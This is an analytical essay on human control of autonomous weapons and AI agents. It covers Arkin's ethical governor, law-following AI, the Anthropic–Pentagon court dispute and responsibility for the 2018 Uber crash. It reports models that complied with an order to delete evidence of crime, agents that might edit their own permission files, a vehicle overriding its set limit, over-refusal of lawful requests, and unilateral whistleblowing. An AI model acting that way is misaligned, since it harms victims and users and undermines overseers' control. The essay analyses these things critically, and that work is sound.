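Halving the area and the time cuts both the wrongful attacks and the tanks destroyed to a quarter. If the commander needs to destroy four tanks and flies four smaller missions, she is back at 0.1 wrongful attacks. Flying at night is better because it removes most of the bulldozers and none of the tanks. A good limit therefore separates civilians from targets, since only shrinking the mission mostly reduces what it achieves. The limit of one attack per mission has a different advantage. Even if the weapon is far worse than its tests suggested and would attack every bulldozer it meets, it can hit only one per mission.

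Someone in the outer loop should review the log afterwards, but that won't quickly show whether the estimated rate of wrongful attacks is wrong. At an average of 0.1 per mission, ten missions in a row would include no wrongful attacks about 37 per cent of the time. If the true rate were twice as high, that would still happen about 14 per cent of the time.

The figure of 0.1 doesn't establish proportionality, because it counts attacks rather than people and leaves out civilians near a real tank. Even a perfect forecast of casualties wouldn't settle the matter, because, as Boulanin and colleagues point out, neither civilian harm nor military advantage is easy to quantify, and no fixed ratio connects the two. Statistics can inform the commander's judgement without replacing it. They are more directly useful for the duty to take precautions. If she could have flown at night and destroyed just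 as many tanks, she had a feasible way to spare civilians and should have used it.

### When the facts change

The commander makes her judgement at launch, and the facts may change before the weapon acts on it. The ICRC's bus is back in civilian service by the time of the strike, so her decision to attack it may have been correct at launch but wrong by then. Attackers must also call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military, which they can't do if nobody is watching.

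Wood replies that circumstances can change even while a bullet is in the air, and that nobody controls outcomes completely. He adds that precautions must become more extensive as the time and distance between release and impact grow. This is right, but circumstances are far more likely to change over minutes or hours than during a bullet's flight. If a bus changes its use twice a day on average, at random times, the chance that it does so while a bullet is in the air is negligible. Over 20 minutes the chance is about 3 per cent, and over two hours about 15 per cent. A commander should therefore decide how long a weapon may operate based on how quickly the relevant facts change, not on how long its fuel lasts.

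Limiting targets to objects that are military by nature only partly solves this problem. Since the surroundings can still change, Boulanin and colleagues would require human supervision "in all but the most static and predictable" environments.

More capable software might notice such changes itself, but its behaviour would be harder to foresee if it learned during the mission. Boulanin and colleagues note that critics call weapons that learn this way "unpredictable by design", and Wood excludes them from his argument. Software that learned from data before deployment and then stays fixed is less of a problem. Testers may be unable to explain its errors, but they can test the version that the commander will use. If the software keeps learning in the field, the test results apply to an earlier version. Wood accepts some opaque software within tight limits, provided it stays fixed. However,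 one of his examples of a controlled device is a thermostat that seems to learn during use how warm its owner feels.

### Command instead of control

Another way to cope with change is to give the machine a purpose and let it work out the details. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose in *Meaningful Human Command* that armed forces speak of "meaningful human command" instead of control. They credit the term to Devitt (2023), who wanted commanders to leave machines advance directives, much as patients leave instructions for their future care. Their own version builds on mission command, in which a commander states the purpose, the acceptable risk and the desired result, and subordinates decide how to achieve it. They argue that continuous control wastes the machine's speed and depends on a communications link that the enemy can attack.

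A fictional story illustrates the idea. A soldier is badly wounded, aircraft can't reach him, and his commander entrusts him to a driverless ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes. She picks the middle one, tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and orders it to report with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the travel time. When its wheels raise too much dust, it slows down, which adds 2 to 3 per cent and stays within her limit. Then it meets a fallen tree. The only detour that keeps it hidden adds 7 per cent, and its message to her doesn't get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, and her approval arrives when it is already partway along.

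Hepworth and colleagues present this as a success, and for a man who needs surgery it probably is. A human driver would have done the same. But the vehicle set aside a limit to serve the purpose behind it. If the tank hunter behaved like this, found no tanks in its area and lost its link, it might search a little further because the commander wanted tanks destroyed. The extra ground could include the building site she had deliberately left out. The fail-safes Boulanin and colleagues describe instead make a weapon stop or return when it reaches the edge of what its users allowed.

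Orders to a machine therefore need to distinguish limits it may weigh against the purpose from limits it may never cross. A limit on travel time can be the first kind, but limits on the area, the types of target and the number of attacks are the second. The expert group's draft had a similar rule on mission parameters, but it was apparently dropped.

The two approaches also differ on what makes delegation safe. Hepworth and colleagues consider greater autonomy necessary for command, since a robot that can do only a few things in very constrained settings is of little use to a commander. They would shape how the machine decides rather than try to predict everything it will do. Boulanin and colleagues hold that the user must be able to predict the weapon's effects, and they rely on constraints to make this possible. A human subordinate earns wide discretion through training, shared norms and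 accountability for mistakes. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that mutual trust doesn't carry over to machines. Their proposal seems much better suited to transporting casualties and supplies than to choosing what to attack.

### Wider limits under pressure

People can loosen limits too. After several missions without finding a tank, a commander whose superiors want results may double both the area and the time allowed, which raises the expected number of wrongful attacks from 0.1 to 0.4. If she does this in small steps, no single step may look reckless. Wood's argument doesn't cover this case well, because he assumes that users act in good faith, and a commander acting in good faith can still loosen the limits this way.

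Kahn and colleagues interpret the use of Lavender as reflecting the confidence level commanders would accept, which suggests how much can depend on such a setting. This doesn't show that anyone loosened the setting under pressure, but the danger is real enough to plan for. An army could let wider limits expire after one mission, or require the signature of an officer outside the commander's chain of command. It could also have software refuse any setting above a fixed maximum, as far as engineers can encode one. Limits have a practical advantage over a supervisor's silence because they leave a record. If every change is logged with a name, a time and a reason, a reviewer can see who doubled the area and when.

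### Permissions and budgets for software agents

Wood says that his reasoning applies to autonomous systems generally, and much of it does fit software agents. Suppose a company manager lets an agent order office supplies from ten approved suppliers until Friday evening, spending up to €200 per order and €2,000 in total. These limits correspond to the commander's. The supplier list replaces the target type, the agent's access rights set its area, Friday evening is the time limit, and the budget restricts how much it can do. If the manager understands what the agent tends to get wrong, the agent extends her will in Wood's sense, even if she doesn't look at any orders until Monday.

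In some ways the manager's position is better than the commander's. If the payment system enforces the budget, the agent can't spend more than €2,000 however badly it misreads the task, whereas a limit of one attack doesn't restrict how many people that attack kills. She can return most wrong orders. She can also control the agent's surroundings more completely than an army can control a valley, for example by letting it practise on a copy of the ordering system that isn't connected to any supplier.

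But a budget limits only the harm that costs the company money. An agent that may read customer files and send emails can leak the files without spending anything, although each permission looks harmless alone. The manager has to consider what the permissions allow in combination, just as the planners had to connect the bulldozers with the building site. Her calculations would also be less reliable. A tank hunter attacks one class of object, so testers can estimate its error rate. An agent that follows instructions in ordinary language can go wrong in ways that nobody has listed, which makes its error rate harder to estimate.

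The agent must also be unable to change or bypass its limits. A drone can't enlarge its fuel tank, but a software agent that can edit files may be able to edit the file that holds its own permissions, or find a password that opens another system. A spending limit enforced by the bank is therefore more reliable than the same limit written into the agent's instructions. For actions that no budget can cap and nobody can undo, such as publishing customer data or deleting the only copy of a database, the manager should either withhold permission or require the agent to wait for a person's approval.

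## Can the machine be made to keep the rules itself, even against its user?

The commander who keeps her tank-hunting weapon away from the building site wants to spare the people working there. Another commander might draw the search area around the site to frighten the workers away. He understands the weapon, has enough time to decide and can call it back. Better training and a clearer screen would only make him more effective at frightening them.

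A user who wants the machine to break the rules, or doesn't mind if it does, lacks what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions, and no designer can build those into a user. Limits on where and when the machine operates don't help either, because the user sets them. Only somebody else or the machine itself can prevent the breach.

### What troops in Iraq admitted

In 2006 a US Army team that studied the mental health of troops in Iraq also asked them about their conduct. According to Harben (2007) in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*, it was the first such team to examine ethical behaviour. The anonymous survey, usually called MHAT IV, covered 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines, according to the Sun Journal.

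About 10 per cent of the soldiers and Marines surveyed admitted that they had abused noncombatants or damaged their property, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*. Fewer than half would report a comrade for mistreating a civilian. Misconduct rose with stress, and soldiers who screened positive for mental health problems were twice as likely to hit or kick a noncombatant. The team's report also found that only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect. More than a third of each group would have allowed torture to save a comrade's life.

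In the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, an Army official said that troops who had such thoughts had not acted on them or mistreated anyone, and she credited leadership and training. Her account is hard to reconcile with the 10 per cent who admitted abuse or damage.

Arkin used the survey to support his claim that machines might one day obey the laws of war more faithfully than soldiers. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he gives several reasons besides machines' lack of fear and anger. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can wait to see whether an approaching man is armed. It also doesn't have to interpret new information to fit existing expectations. People under stress tend to do this, and Arkin thinks it contributed to the Vincennes disaster. A robot working beside soldiers could also report their misconduct,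 which might make them behave better.

The survey supports only half of this argument, because it shows that soldiers fall short but contains no figures for machines. It also counts damaged property together with abuse, so nobody can derive a rate of unlawful killing from it. The link with stress suggests a remedy that doesn't require robots, since the study team thought that shorter deployments or longer intervals between them would help troops recover.

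Arkin's comparison also leaves out the people who give the robot its orders. On 16 March 1968 American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, but some refused to take part. Hugh Thompson, an Army helicopter pilot, landed between the troops and a group of villagers, told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked, and got the villagers flown to safety. Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty during the false alarm of 1983, also departed from what his superiors expected, though he faced no unlawful order. He later admitted he had never been quite sure the alarm was false.

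Most of the soldiers at My Lai didn't refuse, and people remember refusals better than compliance. Still, an army that replaces a hundred soldiers with obedient machines loses a hundred people who might refuse an order or report it. Robots with the same software will probably all comply, unless that software contains a reason to refuse.

### The ethical governor

Arkin tried to supply such a reason. He described a prototype with Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (2009). The governor, named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast, is a separate piece of software between the program that proposes an attack and the weapon that carries it out.

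Suppose the tank hunter has a governor, and its targeting software proposes to fire a large missile at a tank 60 metres from a clinic. The check then runs roughly as follows:

1. The governor converts sensor data into statements that it can reason with, for example that the object is a tank and that the building beside it is a clinic.
2. It compares the proposed attack with a list of prohibitions, which come from the law of war and from the rules of engagement (a military's own orders about when its forces may fire). One violated prohibition is enough to block the attack.
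3. It looks for an obligation that calls for the attack, such as a mission order to destroy tanks in this area. Without one the weapon may not fire, even if nothing prohibits the attack.
4. It estimates the civilian harm from each available weapon and firing position, and compares the estimate with the most harm that the target's military importance allows.
5. It permits the attack, changes it or blocks it.

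As an invented example of the fourth step, suppose the large missile would destroy the tank 90 per cent of the time and kill three civilians on average, while a smaller one would destroy it 75 per cent of the time and kill 0.4 civilians on average. If the target is important enough to justify at most one expected civilian death, the governor substitutes the smaller missile. If the limit is 0.2, the governor permits neither missile.

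The governor holds fire by default, as a weapon does when it has to wait for a person's approval. It allows an attack only when there is a reason to attack and no reason not to.

Arkin and his colleagues demonstrated all this only in simulation, with a virtual uncrewed aircraft. They modelled one scenario on a 2006 event in Afghanistan, when American forces saw a large group of Taliban at a funeral and held fire because the group was in a cemetery. The simulated governor also blocked the attack. The demonstration showed that software can apply encoded rules to a described situation. The simulation supplied the description, so the program never had to identify a cemetery from a blurred image.

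### What the rules leave to judgement

Proportionality is hard to encode because no common unit measures civilian harm and military advantage. The governor avoids the comparison by having people rate the importance of targets beforehand and turning each rating into a limit on civilian harm. But the rating may stay the same when the target's value changes. For example, a tank that guards a bridge matters a great deal only until the bridge collapses.

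Distinction has a similar problem, because a person's status often depends on context. A man with a rifle may be a fighter, a policeman or a farmer guarding his goats, and software that can't tell which he is can't reliably follow a rule against shooting farmers. Every later step also depends on identifying people and objects correctly. If the software mistakes the clinic for a warehouse, the governor can apply all its rules correctly and still permit an attack that destroys the clinic.

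In *The Ethical and Legal Implications of Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini cite a 2013 report by Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, for the general objection that complying with the law of war takes human judgement. They consider weapons that react to incoming projectiles much less problematic, because these weapons repeat a small set of actions in structured, predictable surroundings. An ethical governor should also work best in such surroundings, but armies need it least there. Its inputs are least reliable in the cases that call for restraint on a commander's wishes, such as a raid on a village.

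Arkin answers most of these objections. He compares the governor with soldiers, who also misidentify targets and have no formula for proportionality, and he doesn't claim that it would be perfect. He proposes it for narrow missions, such as countering snipers or clearing buildings, where robots would work alongside soldiers. A robot can hold fire when the situation is unclear, since it has no life of its own to protect. He also supported a moratorium on such weapons until researchers could show that the weapons met the standard set by soldiers.

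It is fair to compare the machine with soldiers, but nobody has tested the comparison empirically, and the simulation is no substitute for such a test. The reply about doubt works only if the machine can detect its own uncertainty, and its software may be wrong about the clinic while assigning high confidence to its answer.

None of these replies deals with a hostile user. The commander who wants to hit the building site could rate an unimportant target as vital, which would raise the limit from one expected death to five and allow the large missile again. He could enter the workers' canteen in the database as a barracks. Arkin's design also lets an authorised person override a refusal by expressly accepting responsibility for the override. That leaves a useful record and may deter a commander who fears a trial, but it doesn't stop one who expects his superiors to approve. Somebody other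 than the user has to control the ratings, the database and the override if the machine is to keep the rules against the user's will.

### Agents that refuse unlawful instructions

Arkin's governor needs engineers to translate each rule into code. Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that this is no longer necessary, because current AI systems can read laws in ordinary language and reason about them. They propose that AI agents, at least in high-stakes settings such as government, should be loyal to their users but refuse to take illegal actions for them.

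Their main worry is the "AI henchman", an agent that breaks the law whenever its user wants it to. A human subordinate who receives a criminal order may refuse out of conscience or fear of prison, but the threat of prison doesn't deter software. Governments have also needed many people to cooperate in large abuses, which has given officials, soldiers and clerks some power to obstruct them. If agents did the same work without objecting, a few people at the top could break the law on a scale that once took thousands of willing helpers.

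O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law place duties directly on AI agents without giving them the rights of persons. Who pays or goes to prison when an agent breaks such a duty is a separate question. The duty would mainly give designers a standard to build to and governments a condition an agent must meet before they deploy it.

An agent still has to know which law applies. O'Keefe and colleagues focus on core parts of constitutional and criminal law, which most people would want an agent to respect. But criminal law in some countries forbids peaceful criticism of the government, so an agent that obeyed it would help suppress dissent. An agent that works across borders may also face conflicting laws.

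The next difficulty is interpretation. In 2002 lawyers at the US Justice Department advised that harsh interrogation methods were legal, and the department withdrew their main memorandum two years later. An agent that deferred to government lawyers would have helped with those interrogations, but one that relied on its own reading would have overruled the officials whose job was to interpret the law, and such an agent will someday overrule them mistakenly. A court can settle the question, but usually long after the agent has had to act. A reasonable compromise is for the agent to refuse to commit clear crimes and, in doubtful cases, to pause and refer the question to someone outside the user's chain of command.

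Finally, agents will refuse lawful requests. If 10 of 10,000 instructions are unlawful, and an agent recognises 90 per cent of those but also wrongly refuses 1 per cent of the rest, it stops nine unlawful acts and obstructs about 100 lawful ones. Users will look for a way to switch the refusals off. A subtler error is refusing to help people get around rules that are unjust, absurd or illegitimate, where a sensible person might help. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that language models do this.

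### Do models recognise a crime?

*I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes a test in which a company's chief executive tells an AI agent to delete messages that are evidence of fraud and violent crime. Each model went through the scenario ten times.

| Model | Response to the illegal instruction |
|---|---|
| Amazon Nova 2, GLM 4.7 | Always followed it |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | Followed it nine times out of ten |
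| Llama 3.3 | Mostly followed it |
| Grok-4 | Followed it half the time |
| OpenAI o3, GPT-5.2 | Always refused |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4 | Always refused |

These results come from one scenario, and newer models have since replaced many of those tested. Even so, the models differed strikingly in how they responded to a plainly illegal instruction. Nova 2 sometimes reasoned explicitly that it was committing a crime and then issued the command anyway. So recognising illegality isn't enough, and whether an agent acts on what it recognises seems to depend largely on how its developer trained it. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes not only refused but tried to warn other employees or the authorities, much like the robot that Arkin hoped would report soldiers. Such warnings are welcome when the crime is real, but the prospect of an agent sending them because it has misunderstood is alarming.

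Most unlawful acts are less obvious. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests agents with harmless requests that they can carry out lawfully or unlawfully under EU law, in areas such as data protection and discrimination. For example, an agent asked to email a firm's past customers might include people who had withdrawn their consent. The user may not intend any breach, so an agent that only looks for bad intentions will miss the problem.

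The choice of law also matters in testing. *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (2025) introduces a set of 5,747 illicit instructions that cover 269 types of offence under Chinese and American law. A developer who wants one model to do well in both jurisdictions has to decide what the model should do where their laws differ. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score, so the test doesn't measure how often a model refuses requests wrongly.

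### Anthropic and the Pentagon

If a machine is to refuse some of its user's orders, someone else has to decide which ones. In 2026 Anthropic and the US defence department disputed whether a supplier may make that decision for a military customer. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under looser terms than ordinary customers had. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations, for instance, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

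Anthropic argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause. It also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another supplier.

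The Pentagon objected to a supplier having any say over lawful operations. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over his department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, feared that the company might disable or alter the model during combat. He also said that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to phone for permission whenever it wanted an exception. Joel Thayer, who works at a think tank that supports the government's position, writes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a vital vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses.

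The Pentagon and Anthropic claimed to want much the same thing on autonomous weapons. A Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. They disagreed about who should make the rule. The Pentagon has the better claim to decide how to fight, since it answers to an elected president and to Congress. But Anthropic may still warn about reliability, just as a manufacturer that knows its ladder holds 100 kilograms may say so to any customer. Its position on surveillance is more ambitious, because it asked for a limit that it believed the law had failed to provide.

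Anthropic's terms did not give it a veto in practice. The district court found it undisputed that Anthropic could neither enforce the terms technically nor see how the Pentagon used the model. Once the Pentagon had a copy, the company couldn't change it or shut it down. A commander could have broken the terms without being stopped, and Anthropic might never have found out. Training can impose a limit that the terms could not, because a model trained to refuse a request can refuse it wherever it runs. The court also noted that the Pentagon and cloud providers test each new version before approving it, so they can look for unwanted refusals beforehand.

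### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic didn't give way by Hegseth's deadline of 27 February. That day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a "supply chain risk" and barring military contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon relied on two statutes.

The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. It held that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, given it no chance to respond beforehand, and misused a law about adversaries who sabotage military systems. The judge added that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

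On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon under a broader law from 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to deny its function. As Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports, the majority held that good intentions make no difference. It accepted that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and reasoned that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

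Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's commentary, adds that the majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency. This was apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, according to the California court. The California judge saw no sign of malice or even negligence in the handful of mistaken refusals, which Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix, but the D.C. Circuit majority treated them as support for a national security risk.

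Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the 2018 law at deliberate subversion, not at a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

The dispute concerned uses that the Pentagon regarded as lawful, so the court didn't decide whether a supplier may train a model to refuse crimes. But if the majority's test is what the supplier does to the model, regardless of why, a supplier can't be sure that it may build in such refusals, especially since a model may sometimes refuse a lawful order by mistake. A government that wanted law-following agents could remove the doubt by asking for them in its contracts.

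Neither ruling has settled the dispute. The California court's injunction still blocks the broader measures, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains, while the Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep Anthropic's products out of its own systems and contracts. The Pentagon has stopped using them, according to a spokesperson quoted in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels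 Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 it had reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive.

### Congress

A legislature can bind the military without leaving the choice of rules to a supplier. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill in June to ensure that humans keep authority over the lethal use of force. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). Such a rule would apply to every supplier, and Congress could change it in public. Depending on its wording, it might still allow a commander to exercise authority over lethal force from the outer loop.

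The provision isn't law yet. The House narrowly passed its own version of the bill in July, but Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version to protest the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that negotiations over a final text are still under way.

Even a statute would depend partly on the user it is meant to restrain. War on the Rocks reports that the administration has responded to some recent defence statutes by denying Congress's authority to limit its power, or by refusing to follow them. If the executive disobeys, Congress can't enforce its requirements directly and would have to withhold money, use its oversight powers or, in the extreme case, impeach.

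## Who answers for harm when human control was weak?

When nothing prevents or stops a breach, the only enforcement left is for a court to punish somebody or make somebody pay compensation. Punishment generally requires a person who knew, or should have known, what might happen and who could have acted otherwise. If a driver has an unforeseeable heart attack and hits a cyclist, sending him to prison would be unfair and would not deter similar accidents. Compensation does not always require these conditions. In many countries, a manufacturer must compensate people injured by its faulty product even if nobody at the company was careless.

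Effective oversight also depends on knowledge and the power to act, so weak control undermines enforcement by making a breach more likely and giving the operator a good defence at trial.

### A machine that nobody could predict

Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). In his account, whoever operates an ordinary machine answers for the result if the machine behaves as its manual describes. If its brakes fail, which the operator can't control, the manufacturer may have to answer instead. But a machine that learns can change its behaviour after it leaves the factory. Matthias argued that its operator and manufacturer then can't predict, even in principle, what it will do, so it would be wrong to hold either of them responsible. Society could give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or live with a responsibility gap.

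The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents the argument that the less people can directly control a technology or intervene in what it does, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible. This argument applies less well to software that stays fixed after training, although testers still can't try every situation the software will encounter.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the problem to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could make choices they hadn't foreseen. The commander who sent it didn't choose this attack. Punishing the weapon makes no sense, because it can't suffer. Sparrow held that fighting a war justly requires somebody to answer for the deaths in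 it, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

The argument is weakest in its step about the commander. If she knows that nobody can predict what the weapon will do and releases it anyway, she has risked other people's lives and can be responsible for the resulting harm because of that decision, as a drunk driver can. The argument for a responsibility gap is more convincing when she had good reason to trust the weapon, such as years of faultless tests, and it failed anyway.

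Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates such a gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), he describes responsibility as a flexible practice that can extend to new kinds of machines. People can ask what an act reveals about someone's character, demand reasons for it or impose sanctions, and these responses needn't all be directed at the same person. If the tank-hunting weapon kills a bulldozer driver, the engineers can owe his family an explanation and the army can withdraw the weapon, even if nobody deserves prison. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* also argues that autonomous systems don't necessarily create a gap and that a gap isn't necessarily a problem.

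People build autonomous machines and can choose to use them because they are cheaper than the alternative, so the harm they cause is unlike a death by lightning, which people live with as nobody's fault. The sceptics make a good case that somebody can nearly always be asked to explain the harm, repair it or pay for it. But they don't show that somebody always deserves punishment, which the bulldozer driver's family may also want.

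### The nearest operator

People often find someone to blame soon after an accident, but Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worries that they pick the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system. Elish says this can happen unintentionally or intentionally.

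One of her main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted. Two weeks after the accident began, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming it primarily on human error.

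Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Workers had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this either. A clogged pipe that helped start the accident had caused trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor. The operators acted on what their instruments showed, much like the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

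### What happened in Tempe

The 2018 Uber crash is a harder case, because the operator could have prevented it. On the evening of 18 March, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, an Uber employee named Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat to supervise the car. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

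| Seconds before impact | What the car did | What the driver did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drove at about 71 km/h | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle | Looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Reclassified her several times, as an unknown object, a vehicle and a bicycle | Looked down |
| 1.5 | Placed her partly in its lane and planned to steer around her | Looked down |
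| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and suppressed braking for one second | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Looked at the road |
| 0.02 | Returned control to the driver | Turned the wheel |

The car tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds before hitting her at 63 km/h, but its software did not recognize that she was crossing the road. Whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept treating a moving person as a new object. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's drivers told investigators they encountered them routinely.

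Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the car was supposed to check the hazard or the driver to take over, but the system didn't alert her when the second began. If full braking could no longer prevent a collision, the system wasn't designed to brake hard just to soften the impact. Uber's system also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking, because the radars could interfere with each other and the brakes couldn't handle commands from both systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. Its system would have avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 16 km/h in the other three.

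Vasquez had looked towards the bottom of the centre console for about a third of the time the car was moving on public roads. She did so 23 times in the last three minutes. Streaming service records show that a television programme was playing on her account throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction at the time. Her lawyers later said that she was reading work messages on a company phone while the programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

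How much control Vasquez had depended on whether she was watching the road. Herzberg was about 107 metres ahead, in Vasquez's clear line of sight, when the radar first detected her. At roughly 20 metres per second, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 30 metres before braking, then needs about 22 metres more to stop with the braking force that police calculated for that car and road. An attentive driver could therefore have stopped with half the distance to spare. A driver who waited for the car's alert would have had less than four metres. The NTSB also found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

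### Who answered for Herzberg's death

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. But the agency called the driver's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", so the company should have planned for it.

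Uber had plenty of warning, having caught 18 drivers breaking its ban on mobile phones between April 2017 and February 2018. It retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. Its cameras filmed every driver, but managers checked the recordings infrequently, usually after someone had reported a possible violation. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at Vasquez's recordings before the crash, although she had driven the same loop 73 times in autonomous mode.

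In autumn 2017 Uber had also removed the second employee from each car, which allowed it to put more cars on the road. This employee had monitored the car's path on a laptop and noted unusual events. The company argued that a new tablet made the work simple enough for one person. Uber had no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan.

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so the attorney for another county, Polk, decided whether to charge the company. In March 2019, eight months before the safety agency adopted its report, she wrote in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, without giving reasons (Polk, 2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, as Shepardson reported for Reuters. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and received three years of supervised probation. The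 prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that such a crash was bound to happen with only one employee in the car.

Uber did face some consequences. Meyer (2019), in *Uber Cleared Over Arizona Pedestrian’s Self-Driving Car Death*, reports that the company settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme. The governor had already suspended its permission to test there. But a settlement involves no public finding that the company did wrong.

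Vasquez only partly fits Elish's concept. She could see the road and reach the brake, and nobody forced her to look away, so it was reasonable to hold her responsible for something. But it was unfair that prosecutors brought no criminal charges against the people who left her alone at a monotonous task, knew that drivers used their phones, and hardly ever checked.

### Rules on human review and the person they expose

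In 2025 Chiodo and colleagues used the crash to argue that legal rules on human review invite scapegoating. European law, as they read it, relies on a reviewer near the end of the process to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. They warn that she might have to be superhuman to do this. The output she reviews may come from software whose workings she can't inspect. If it harms someone, her part is the easiest to identify because she was the last person to handle the decision.

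Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that the GDPR and the AI Act reduce this danger by placing duties on companies. But an injured person may still sue the clerk, whose name is on the file, for negligence. The Tempe crash illustrates the danger but is weaker as proof of the argument, because it didn't happen under European rules on human review. They also go too far when they write that the law failed to hold Uber accountable in any form, given the settlement and the suspension. They would make an exception for seriously negligent operators, which a prosecutor could say covers a driver who watches television.

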